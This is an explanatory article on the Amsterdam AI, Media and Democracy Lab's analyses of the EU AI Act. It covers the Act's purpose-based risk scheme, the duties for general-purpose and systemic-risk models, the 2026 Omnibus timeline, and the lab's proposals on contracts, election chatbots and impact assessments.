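# The Amsterdam AI, Media and Democracy Lab on the EU AI Act and general-purpose AI

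## The lab and the law it studies

The AI, Media and Democracy Lab is a research group in Amsterdam that studies how artificial intelligence affects journalism, elections and public debate. Its members are lawyers, communication scientists and computer scientists. Several have written about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, since it was a draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and some of its rules will not apply until 2028.

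Much of what these researchers have written about the Act concerns the difficulty of regulating AI according to its purpose. The drafters assumed in 2021 that the maker of an AI system knows what it is for, and that a regulator can judge the danger from that purpose. This works for software that reads X-rays but works badly for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The company behind a chatbot cannot know whether the next customer wants a limerick or advice on a tenancy dispute.

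### The lab and its people

Three institutions run the lab: the University of Amsterdam, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. *UvA, HvA and CWI launch AI Media & Democracy Lab* (2021), the University of Amsterdam's launch announcement of 22 February, lists law as one of five disciplines, alongside ethics, communication science, media studies and computer science. The founders first planned to work on news recommendation and on a dashboard showing how political parties target online advertising at particular voters before an election, plans that had little to do with legislation.

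A year later, in January 2022, the Dutch Research Council (NWO), a public funder of science, awarded the lab 2.1 million euros. Five projects shared almost 11 million euros in that round, as the University of Amsterdam reported in *AI, Media & Democracy Lab receives more than 2 million euros* (2022). The programme funds "ELSA Labs", which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI together with companies, public bodies and citizens. The lab officially opened on 14 September 2022, according to CWI's *AI, Media & Democracy*. The funded project runs from November 2022 to the end of October 2027, according to its project page, *AI, Media & Democracy Lab (ELSA Lab)*. This is why some accounts date the lab to 2021 and others to 2022.

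The lab's partners include the broadcasters RTL, NPO and the BBC, the newspaper publisher DPG Media, the Dutch Media Authority and the Dutch Ministry of the Interior. These partnerships give the researchers good access to newsrooms, but also mean that they comment on rules that bind some of their own partners. This is relevant to their arguments about how much the law should demand of a newspaper and how much of the technology company that supplies it.

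Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology, and Claes de Vreese, a communication scholar, lead the lab. Its members meet on Tuesdays. *Creating Epistemic Counter-Power*, a book chapter about the lab, describes the two leaders reconsidering their open-house policy because the building had run short of desks. The legal scholars Laurens Naudts and Max van Drunen also write on regulation. The staff page of Sophie Morosoli, who comes from political communication, describes research on what citizens think of AI in journalism and how much they trust it. Stanislaw Piasecki has written with several of these researchers on the Act's transparency rules for news.

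*Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026) is the lab's largest recent work on policy. Thirteen researchers, all but one of them from the lab, wrote it for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. They argue that making the technology safe is not enough. They want public authorities to look at who owns the computing infrastructure and who decides the direction of innovation, and they regard the concentration of both in a handful of companies as a danger to democracy in itself. That is a political position as well as a research finding, and it influences much of the lab's commentary on EU law.

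Nicholas Diakopoulos, Helberger's co-author on *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), the best known of the texts about ChatGPT and the Act, has a looser tie to the lab. According to his author page at Internet Policy Review, he directs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University in the United States and spent the academic year 2022–23 as a visiting researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), one of the institutes whose researchers make up the lab. The essay came out during that visit and lists IViR and Northwestern as its authors' affiliations, but not the lab.

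Helberger and Diakopoulos kept working together after their 2023 essay. In Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), they asked people to imagine their future with a chatbot. The UL Research Institutes funded that study, not the lab's Dutch grant. Calling the 2023 essay the lab's work is shorthand, because the lab's co-leader wrote it with a guest at one of its institutes.

### Risk by declared purpose

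The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. It put a light transparency duty on chatbots and deepfakes, so that people would know they were talking to a machine or looking at a fabricated image. It added no new obligations for other systems.

A system could count as high-risk either because it was a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its maker intended it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It did not list journalism. The maker of a high-risk system had to manage risks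 throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the system so that a human could oversee it.

The Annex III route depends on a system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, called the "user" in early drafts, is the organisation that uses the system in its work. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider because it knows how the system works, while the deployer must mainly follow the instructions and watch for problems. Private individuals have almost no role in the scheme.

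For example, a software firm might sell employers a program specifically for screening CVs and describe that use in its brochure. Annex III of the AI Act covers recruitment, so the program is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. The firm has to test whether the program's training data disadvantage women or older applicants, and the employer has to use the program as the manual prescribes. Both can look up their duties before the program affects any job applicant.

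If the same employer pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, the applicants face much the same danger. But the chatbot's provider never declared recruitment, or anything else, as its purpose, and under the 2021 text its only duty was to ensure people were told they were dealing with a machine. Helberger and Diakopoulos mention judging CVs as something people could already do with ChatGPT. They observe that the professional user of a general-purpose system decides in practice whether a use is high-risk, while the law assigns that decision, and most of the duties, to the provider.

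The adopted Act closes part of this gap. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This does little to help the employer with the chatbot, which would then have to document a model whose training data it has never seen.

### From proposal to law

The law went through several versions, and the lab's publications respond to different ones.

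The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained nothing on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many different purposes. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added rules for it in new Articles 4a to 4c of the position it adopted in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. These rules would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, with the Commission deciding the details. Providers would have been exempt if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The essay of February 2023 responded to this text.

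The European Parliament voted on its own position on 14 June 2023. The position included duties for "foundation models", Parliament's name for large models that others can adapt to many tasks, and replaced the word "user" with "deployer". The three institutions then negotiated a common text behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, and reached a political deal in December 2023. Foundation models were the hardest point. In *The AI Act & ChatGPT*, a talk announced under the lab's name, Helberger claimed that the power play over language models almost made the whole process collapse.

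The final text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dated 13 June 2024. Its articles are numbered differently from those in the drafts, which can mislead readers. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 119 people in EU countries for their opinion of "Article 52", then the transparency duty for chatbots and deepfakes. That duty is in Article 50 of the adopted law, and Article 52 now covers a different subject.

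### The rules for general-purpose models

The negotiators solved this by separating the model from the system. A model, such as one in OpenAI's GPT series, is the trained core; ChatGPT is a system built on it, with an interface. The Act still assigns systems to risk levels according to their purpose. Models have their own chapter, with the main rules in Articles 51 to 55. It covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, almost regardless of their intended purpose.

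Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including publishers' right to reserve their work from text and data mining, and must publish a summary of the content used for training. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with a similar exception for open-source models.

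A second set of obligations applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, for instance to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The open-source exceptions do not apply to these models.

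Article 51 supplies the test for telling such models apart. It presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer performs. A usual rule of thumb multiplies the number of a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text, and then by six. GPT-3, the 2020 ancestor of the first ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

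6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The provider of a model this size would need documentation and a copyright policy but would not have to assess systemic risk, even if a hundred million people used the model, unless the Commission designated it on other grounds. Article 51 allows this, and the number of users is one of the criteria. Under Article 52, a provider may also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The presumption of systemic risk, however, is based on the computation used in training, regardless of how many people use the model.

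### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the dates of some stages. The Commission proposed the amending law, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", on 19 November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems. The legislators say in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states made the burden heavier than they had expected.

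The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the entry on older models, which comes from Article 111 of the 2024 text.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions and general provisions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; the transparency rules of Article 50 apply |
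| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and for child abuse material apply; extra time ends for older systems that generate synthetic content |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

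The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Since August the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above 500 million euros, which include the largest developers. As a last resort, the office can have a model withdrawn from the market.

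It is unclear how strictly the European Commission will enforce the Act. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first step in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and promised to hold more of them. It reserved its formal powers for cases where these dialogues were not enough.

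The Omnibus also treats intended purpose in two opposite ways. For AI inside regulated products, its preamble ties a safety function to the purpose "as determined by the provider". The new ban on sexual deepfakes covers systems intended to make such images, but also any system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by declaring a different purpose. For this one harm, the EU has accepted that what a general-purpose system can foreseeably do may matter as much as its stated purpose.

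Because of the delays, CV-screening programs, the sort of product for which the Commission designed the high-risk rules, will not have to meet those rules until December 2027. Providers of new general-purpose models already have duties that the Commission can enforce, even though its 2021 proposal did not mention such models.

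## The 2023 essay on ChatGPT, and its argument applied to elections

Helberger and Diakopoulos published their essay on 16 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release. The Council had just drafted its rules for general-purpose AI, and the European Parliament was improvising. They write that a week earlier Parliament had reportedly suggested expanding the list of high-risk uses to include deepfakes and AI-written text that readers could mistake for human work. They thought this was the wrong fix, because a longer list of uses does not help much with a technology that is not designed for any particular use.

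### Why ChatGPT did not fit

The argument starts from two premises. The first is that makers of generative AI systems, unlike makers of traditional ones, don't build them for a certain setting and certain conditions of use. The second is that generative systems can be used on a large scale. ChatGPT's users need no training because it produces text that anyone with ordinary communication skills can understand, and about 100 million people were using it within months of its release. Helberger and Diakopoulos trace the system's versatility partly to its training data, about 300 billion words of news, literature, policy documents and personal information.

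Search engines and social networks already had enormous audiences, but they did a fairly limited set of things. A system that almost anyone can use for almost anything is harder to fit into a law that regulates each product according to what it is for.

### A category of its own

The Council tried to deal with this in Article 4b of its draft, which covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". The phrase can be read in two ways, and Helberger and Diakopoulos find both bad.

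On the narrow reading, the provider's duties begin only when somebody uses the system in a high-risk area. That is too late to check the data, because the developer has already collected it and trained the model. If the data are biased, or include material the developer had no right to use, the fault is already in every product that other companies have built on the model.

On the broad reading, a system is high-risk if somebody could use it in a high-risk area, which is true of any general chatbot. It would then have the same duties as a system for judging asylum claims, even if most of its customers used it for low-risk tasks such as writing wedding speeches. The essay warns that this would be over-regulation and does not recommend this approach either.

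Draft Article 4c, which the lab later asked negotiators to delete, made the choice less pressing for providers, because they could avoid the obligations entirely by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Helberger and Diakopoulos call the remaining incentive to think about safety early "potentially close to zero". They add that it was unclear what duties a customer who ignored the instructions would then have.

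The essay proposes putting general-purpose AI in a "general-risk" category instead of sorting it into high and low risk. The category would have duties designed for it, much as the draft Act already treated chatbots and deepfakes separately. The one new duty the essay sketches concerns "extraction fairness", meaning whether the people who created the training data knew of its use and agreed to it, and whether they received credit or payment. The draft's data rules dealt with whether the data were complete, accurate and unbiased. The essay does not say what else the category would require, so it is hard to judge how heavy the burden would be.

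The adopted Act comes close to this in structure. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, whatever the model's risk, and cannot remove them through wording in the instructions. This avoids both bad readings of Article 4b. The duties are light, however, and mostly concern documentation and copyright. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted providers to start with data quality, but the Act's data-quality requirements still apply only to high-risk systems. On extraction fairness, the Act covers only copyright and gives writers no right to credit or payment.

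The old approach still applies in full to systems, as opposed to models. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose, which the provider defines, is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition in a consolidated text. But under the draft guidelines, a high-risk use does not become part of a system's intended purpose just because the provider can foresee it.

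### Watching for risks instead of listing them

Annex III is a closed list, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal act. Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that anyone in early 2023 could write a good list for generative AI. In its proposed additions, Parliament treated inauthentic content as the main danger. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggest several other dangers, among them factual mistakes, loss of privacy, cheaply produced disinformation and people relying on ChatGPT for legal advice. They also mention a "melt-down of regulatory authorities" under the volume of work.

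Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested instead that providers of "very large generative AI models" should have a continuing duty to look for and reduce risks, based on Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 34 applies to very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must regularly assess the systemic risks that arise from their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public security, and then take steps to reduce them. The law lists what to protect, and each company must work out how its own product might damage it. *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023), a note by the European digital-policy organisation Open Future, points to a similar argument by the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List.

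The legislators adopted both the idea and the term "systemic risk". The legal analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, published after the political deal of December 2023, notes that the new chapter follows the DSA's structure, with general duties for everyone and heavier ones for the top tier. But size is measured by computation in the AI Act and by the number of users in the DSA, which is closer to the essay's argument about the scale of use.

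User numbers play a secondary role. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission may designate a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most capable models, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when doing so. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) quote the two criteria that concern users in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which no figure is given. A model that reaches 10,000 business users is therefore presumed to meet one of several criteria, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

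It is less clear whether reach alone could ever be enough. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market due to its reach. The binding definition in Article 3 is narrower, covering risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. A mediocre chatbot with fifty million users would be hard to fit within that definition, even though it fits the recital well.

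Röttger and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Commission's research service, consider it legally feasible to take reach into account, and they argue for doing so more fully than the 2023 essay did. If a popular chatbot tends to argue against regulating AI when the subject comes up, the effect on any one user is slight, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. This could happen even if nobody misuses the model and it is not especially capable. The researchers consider such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

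They propose that companies with many users report each month how many people use each model, a number most of them probably track already. They acknowledge drawbacks: more companies would carry the heavier duties, the regulator would need expertise in social effects as well as security, and some people would say that attention had shifted away from the worst dangers. Providers can show that they comply with the law through a code of practice, and its drafters seem to have shared that last worry. In the third draft, which Röttger and colleagues examined, the four main systemic risks all came from frontier capabilities, while risks to democratic processes appeared in a list of other risks for potential consideration.

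On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Lennett (2023), in *Can Europe's Laws Keep Up with AI's New Arms Race?*, had foreseen that this could happen once the service passed 45 million users. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations, which include assessing risks to electoral processes.

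OpenAI reported 159.1 million search users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search is only part of what people do with ChatGPT, and that the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. They do not settle whether the DSA covers the chat function, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The essay's most concrete proposal will therefore apply to the product that prompted it almost four years after the essay appeared, though under a different law and possibly only in part.

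### Rules written by the companies

If the law does not settle what people may do with a general-purpose system, the provider's terms of use will, which lawyers call private ordering. In early 2023 OpenAI had its own "greater risk" categories, with extra obligations for customers in areas such as healthcare, therapy, finance and news. Not all of these were in Annex III. The provider of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited defamation, harassment and medical advice, among many other things.

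Helberger and Diakopoulos called such rules useful but objected that the stronger party writes them. The provider knows more about the system than the customer does and has an incentive to limit its own liability at the customer's expense. The customer may also need the provider's help to obey the law, for instance to find out about data quality, and the contract determines whether it gets that help. Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore wanted regulators to scrutinise the fairness, quality and adequacy of contract terms and instructions. Open Future was more hopeful about private rule-making and suggested considering how licences that restrict harmful uses could help govern these models alongside regulation.

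Of the three remedies, this is the one the legislators took up least. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for such contracts, but the article does not require any authority to check whether terms are fair. The article also covers only businesses and organisations. The essay criticised the Act because end users were almost absent from it. They still are, and a person who uses a chatbot for purely private purposes does not count as a deployer.

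### Objections to the essay

Many people would argue that the law should regulate the employers and courts that rely on a language model rather than its developer, because the model harms nobody until someone relies on it. The Commission's original proposal came close to this view. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected companies that built high-risk systems to get whatever information they needed from their suppliers. Whether to regulate model developers as well became one of the most heavily lobbied questions of the negotiations.

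The essay answers that a customer can control how it uses a model but cannot repair the training data. This is convincing for biased or unlawfully collected data, but less so for some of the essay's other examples. Whether someone relies too much on ChatGPT's legal advice depends on who is asking and what is at stake, and a developer can do little about either beyond warning people. Röttger and colleagues offer the better argument. If the harm is a slight bias spread over millions of everyday conversations, there is no single high-risk application to regulate, and only the developer can correct the bias.

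A category for all general-purpose systems could also burden small developers, a problem the essay barely addresses. Its monitoring duty applies to "very large" models, but the general-risk category has no lower limit, so a start-up with one modest model would be in the same category as OpenAI. The legislators addressed this by keeping the common duties light, exempting open-source models from some of them and reserving the heavy duties for the top tier. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* defends the result, arguing that the rules target a small number of companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models. A threshold based on users would bring in more companies, some of them small, but it would exempt developers whose models hardly anyone uses.

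Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that the EU has been applying the wrong law to generative AI, and that the DSA, a law about online media, suits it better than the AI Act. In Abiri's view, chatbots continue changes that search engines and social media began, in which a few companies control the flow of information, traditional gatekeepers lose their role, and personalised content shuts people into echo chambers. The AI Act targets measurable harms such as discrimination, but does little about the commercial incentives that make such platforms hard to trust.

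Helberger and Diakopoulos partly agree with this. They too describe the output of generative AI as media, and they borrow from the DSA. The designation of ChatGPT shows that the DSA can cover a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it will also allow outside researchers to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, which the essay did not ask for. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already requesting data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

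But the DSA came to cover ChatGPT because of its search function and huge audience, and a model inside an employer's recruitment software has neither. Abiri makes a good case about chatbots as a source of news and opinion, but that is only one use of general-purpose AI.

### A political party and its chatbot

Helberger and de Vreese (2024), in *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, applied the argument about contracts to political campaigns. Their article appeared on 7 June 2024, during the European Parliament elections. By then, most major AI companies had signed a voluntary accord promising to limit deceptive election content, and the AI Act was about to add binding rules. Late in the negotiations, the legislators had extended the high-risk list to AI systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. This provision, now point 8(b) of Annex III, excludes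 tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

Helberger and de Vreese saw promise in this. The provider of such a system would have to manage all kinds of risk beyond deepfakes, including the risk that someone uses it to talk people out of voting. The provider would also have to check the training data. They suggested that this could rule out data from forums where men are heavily overrepresented, or data that still contain content from Russian and Chinese bots.

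They worry about who the provider would be. Suppose a political party takes a general chatbot, gives it a friendly name and the party manifesto, and puts it on the party's website to win over undecided voters. The developer's terms of use forbid campaigning, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

This chatbot falls under point 8(b). The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes among its examples a chatbot for political actors that simulates a dialogue with voters to persuade them. The developer never intended such a use, so its product was not high-risk when it came onto the market. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever turns a system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, and this explicitly includes general-purpose systems. The party is therefore the provider, with all the high-risk duties, and must answer for the quality of the training data.

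Under Article 25(2), the developer is then no longer the provider of that specific system. Ordinarily it must still help, which under the amendments of July 2026 means supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that others are not to change its system into a high-risk one. Helberger and de Vreese interpret terms of use that ban campaigning as having this effect.

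The party must then vouch for data it has never seen, without help from the only company that has seen them, and it is also in breach of contract. Under the 2022 draft of Article 4c, a line in the instructions would have freed the developer from the high-risk requirements. In the adopted Act, such a line still frees the developer, but only from the duty to assist, which is the duty the party most needs it to fulfil.

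Helberger and de Vreese overstate their case when they write that systemic-risk monitoring would also pass to the party. Article 25 transfers the duties attached to high-risk systems, but the duties for general-purpose models stay with the model's developer, whatever its terms of use forbid. If the model is in the systemic-risk tier, its developer must still assess and reduce those risks.

The problem is also narrower than it looked in 2024, because much of what parties do with generative AI falls outside point 8(b). In the European Commission's examples, a system that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver is not high-risk. Asking a chatbot for slogans also does not make the party a provider. A tool that checks the tone of texts people have already written is in scope but can qualify for an exemption. The duties apply to systems that talk to voters, recommend parties to them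 or target advertising at them.

Helberger and de Vreese call the outcome unfair to the party with the persuasive chatbot, and fear that it will widen the gap between rich and poor parties. A developer can reasonably refuse to answer for a party that chose to break its terms, but only if it enforces them. Otherwise it keeps the customer while avoiding responsibility. A duty that nobody in the party's position can fulfil also amounts to a prohibition. Some voters might welcome one, but the legislators put election systems on the high-risk list, which permits them under conditions, rather than among the banned practices.

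The Commission may be moving towards the lab's position. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), examines how the Commission's draft guidelines treat general-purpose chatbots in elections. The draft excludes them from point 8(b) if they "offer sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes", for example by declining to give voting advice. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as high-risk. Its developer would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and a sentence in the terms of use might not be enough to avoid this. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's position that only the intended purpose counts. EPD has asked the Commission to state the rule openly and to say which safeguards are sufficient. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

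These high-risk duties do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so a party that launches a persuasive chatbot today does not have to document its training data or set up a risk management system under the Act. The transparency rules of Article 50 already apply, so voters must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The 2029 European Parliament elections will be the first under the full rules.

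## The 2023 recommendations to the EU's negotiators

In July 2023 the lab and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making, invited academics and campaigners to a workshop at the University of Amsterdam to turn the lab's criticism of the draft Act into demands that legislators could use. The European Parliament had adopted its position the month before, and the trilogue had begun. In September the two organisations published the recommendations as an eight-page brief, *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023).

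The brief lists 21 participants, including five each from AlgorithmWatch and the University of Amsterdam, and Diakopoulos from Northwestern. Most of the others were academics, in fields from public law to health statistics. None worked for an AI developer or a regulator, which may be why the brief has almost nothing on what its demands would cost. According to a footnote, participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

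The Alfred Landecker Foundation supported the work, according to AlgorithmWatch's launch page for the brief. On 15 September the organisers deleted a recommendation on copyright law and updated the list of authors. They had promised a fuller version, and Helberger, Naudts and colleagues followed with *The Amsterdam Paper* in 2024.

### The demands

The organisers wanted definitions that an outsider could apply without knowing the provider's intentions. The Council had defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intended to perform generally applicable functions. Parliament's definition covered systems that could be adapted to uses they were not intentionally designed for. Under either wording, a company could argue about what it had intended. The organisers also asked for definitions not tied to a particular technology, because technical details can become loopholes.

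To address the concern about one-sided contracts raised in the February essay, AlgorithmWatch and the lab asked negotiators to delete the Article 4c opt-out and let regulators check whether contract terms are fair. They also wanted a legal duty of mutual assistance. Providers would help deployers comply with the Act in both low-risk and high-risk uses, and deployers would pass on information that providers and affected people needed.

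The most demanding recommendation was a continuous impact assessment by both providers and deployers. The organisers preferred this to a risk assessment, which looks for threats from a particular product, because an impact assessment covers wider effects on people, society and the environment. Each company would examine what it controls. For example, a developer can test whether a model describes male and female job candidates differently, but only the employer knows what it does with the descriptions. Providers and at least the high-risk deployers would publish their assessments, and independent auditors would check them. Researchers and civil society groups would get access to data, as Article 40 of the DSA provides for large platforms.

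Read literally, this requirement would cover every deployer of a general-purpose system. A florist who answers emails with a chatbot would have to assess its effects on human dignity, copyright, workers' rights and the environment, and keep that assessment up to date for as long as the shop used the chatbot. The organisers asked legislators only to "consider" treating smaller deployers differently. This broad scope is the weakest part of the proposal, and the February essay had warned against this kind of over-regulation.

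The organisers also wanted new rights for the people affected, including the right to an explanation of any decision taken with the help of general-purpose AI, to consult a human, to object, and to keep personal data from their conversations out of later training. People would be able to enforce these rights against any company in the value chain, so a rejected job applicant, for example, would not first have to work out whether the employer, the software firm or the model's developer had caused the problem. Once someone had alleged plausible harm, the company would have to prove that it had done all it reasonably could to prevent it.

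The organisers wanted all of this to be binding law, because they argued that self-regulation could not replace rules made through democratic decisions. They also did not trust technical standards to protect fundamental rights, because the standard-setting process treats rights as a matter of product safety and industry is far better represented in it than civil society. They wanted the Commission to set the method for impact assessments in a delegated act, a binding legal instrument that supplements the main law.

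### The case for codes of conduct

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing nearly the opposite, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argue that the risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. They wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose systems and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

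Developers would have had to provide a "model card" for each model, with details such as its size, intended use and limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, legislators could add sanctions after studying what had gone wrong.

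There is a good case for this, because in 2023 regulators had no settled method for measuring the danger of a language model, and a bad rule in an EU regulation takes years to remove. Mistakes would do the most harm to young European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which have fewer lawyers than Google. But the later sanctions would have applied only to breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer that published an accurate model card for a badly biased model would have faced little risk of being punished.

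Google had made a more technical objection in October. Negotiators were considering common duties for all foundation models, with further tiers for "very capable" models and for general-purpose systems used "at scale". In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued that neither computing power nor the number of users measures risk. Two models can require the same computation to train even if only one developer has checked its data and tested the model. Better algorithms can deliver the same performance with less computation. A system with few users can do great damage if they make decisions in critical sectors, and millions of people may use another system for trivial tasks.

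Google preferred tests of what models do, similar to crash tests for cars, but conceded that few such tests were established. It wanted them to be developed through voluntary codes, and wanted legal duties only for general-purpose AI in high-risk applications.

Two days after the three governments circulated their joint paper, Naudts, Spielkamp and colleagues published *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), an op-ed based on the workshop. They accused the governments of being willing to let the whole Act fail, presumably to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. They overstated their case in writing that some governments wanted to exempt generative AI "from any kind of regulation", since the joint paper would have made model cards compulsory and kept AI systems under the Act.

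Most of the op-ed concerns a compromise proposed by Spain, which then held the Council presidency, that would reserve the strict duties for "high-impact" models. Naudts and colleagues partly agreed with Google, writing that a large model is not necessarily unsafe and that an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of harm with an average one. They also objected that the Spanish text delayed monitoring for systemic risks until models became more powerful, although people were already suffering from the misuse of private data and the exploitation of data workers.

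Google concluded that the law should regulate how AI is used. Naudts and colleagues wanted developers and deployers each to have duties for the effects they cause. The February essay's point that customers cannot repair the training data supports their view. The mistreatment of the workers who label the data also supports it, because a rule about applications comes too late to protect them. Google and the three governments have the better argument about harms such as fraud, which depend mostly on the user.

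Helberger later said that the rules on language models nearly made the process fail, which is consistent with reports from that November. Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had suggested that moving the rules out of the Act might unblock the talks, though he did not want to move them, and Agence Europe thought a tiered compromise was becoming less likely. The negotiators reached a deal in December after 38 hours of talks, according to Open Future's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023).

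### What the negotiators adopted

| Article | Demand | Adopted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(63) | Definition that does not depend on intent | Defines a model by its generality and capability | Met |
| 4c (draft) | Deletion of the opt-out | Gone, though a narrower one survives in Article 25 | Mostly met |
| 25 | Fair contracts and mutual assistance | Suppliers must assist providers of high-risk systems | Partly met |
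| 27 | Impact assessments by all providers and deployers | Assessments by some deployers of high-risk systems | Partly met |
| 53 | Assessments by all model providers; respect for creators' rights | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary | Partly met |
| 55 | Continuous assessment of risks to society | Required only for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
| 56 | Binding law in place of self-regulation | Voluntary codes on how to meet binding duties | Partly met |
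| 85 | Right to report breaches and to an effective remedy | Right to complain to an authority | Partly met |
| 86 | Explanation of any decision supported by general-purpose AI | Explanation of certain high-risk decisions | Partly met |
| None | Researchers' access to data, a general right to object, a reversed burden of proof | No such provision | Refused |

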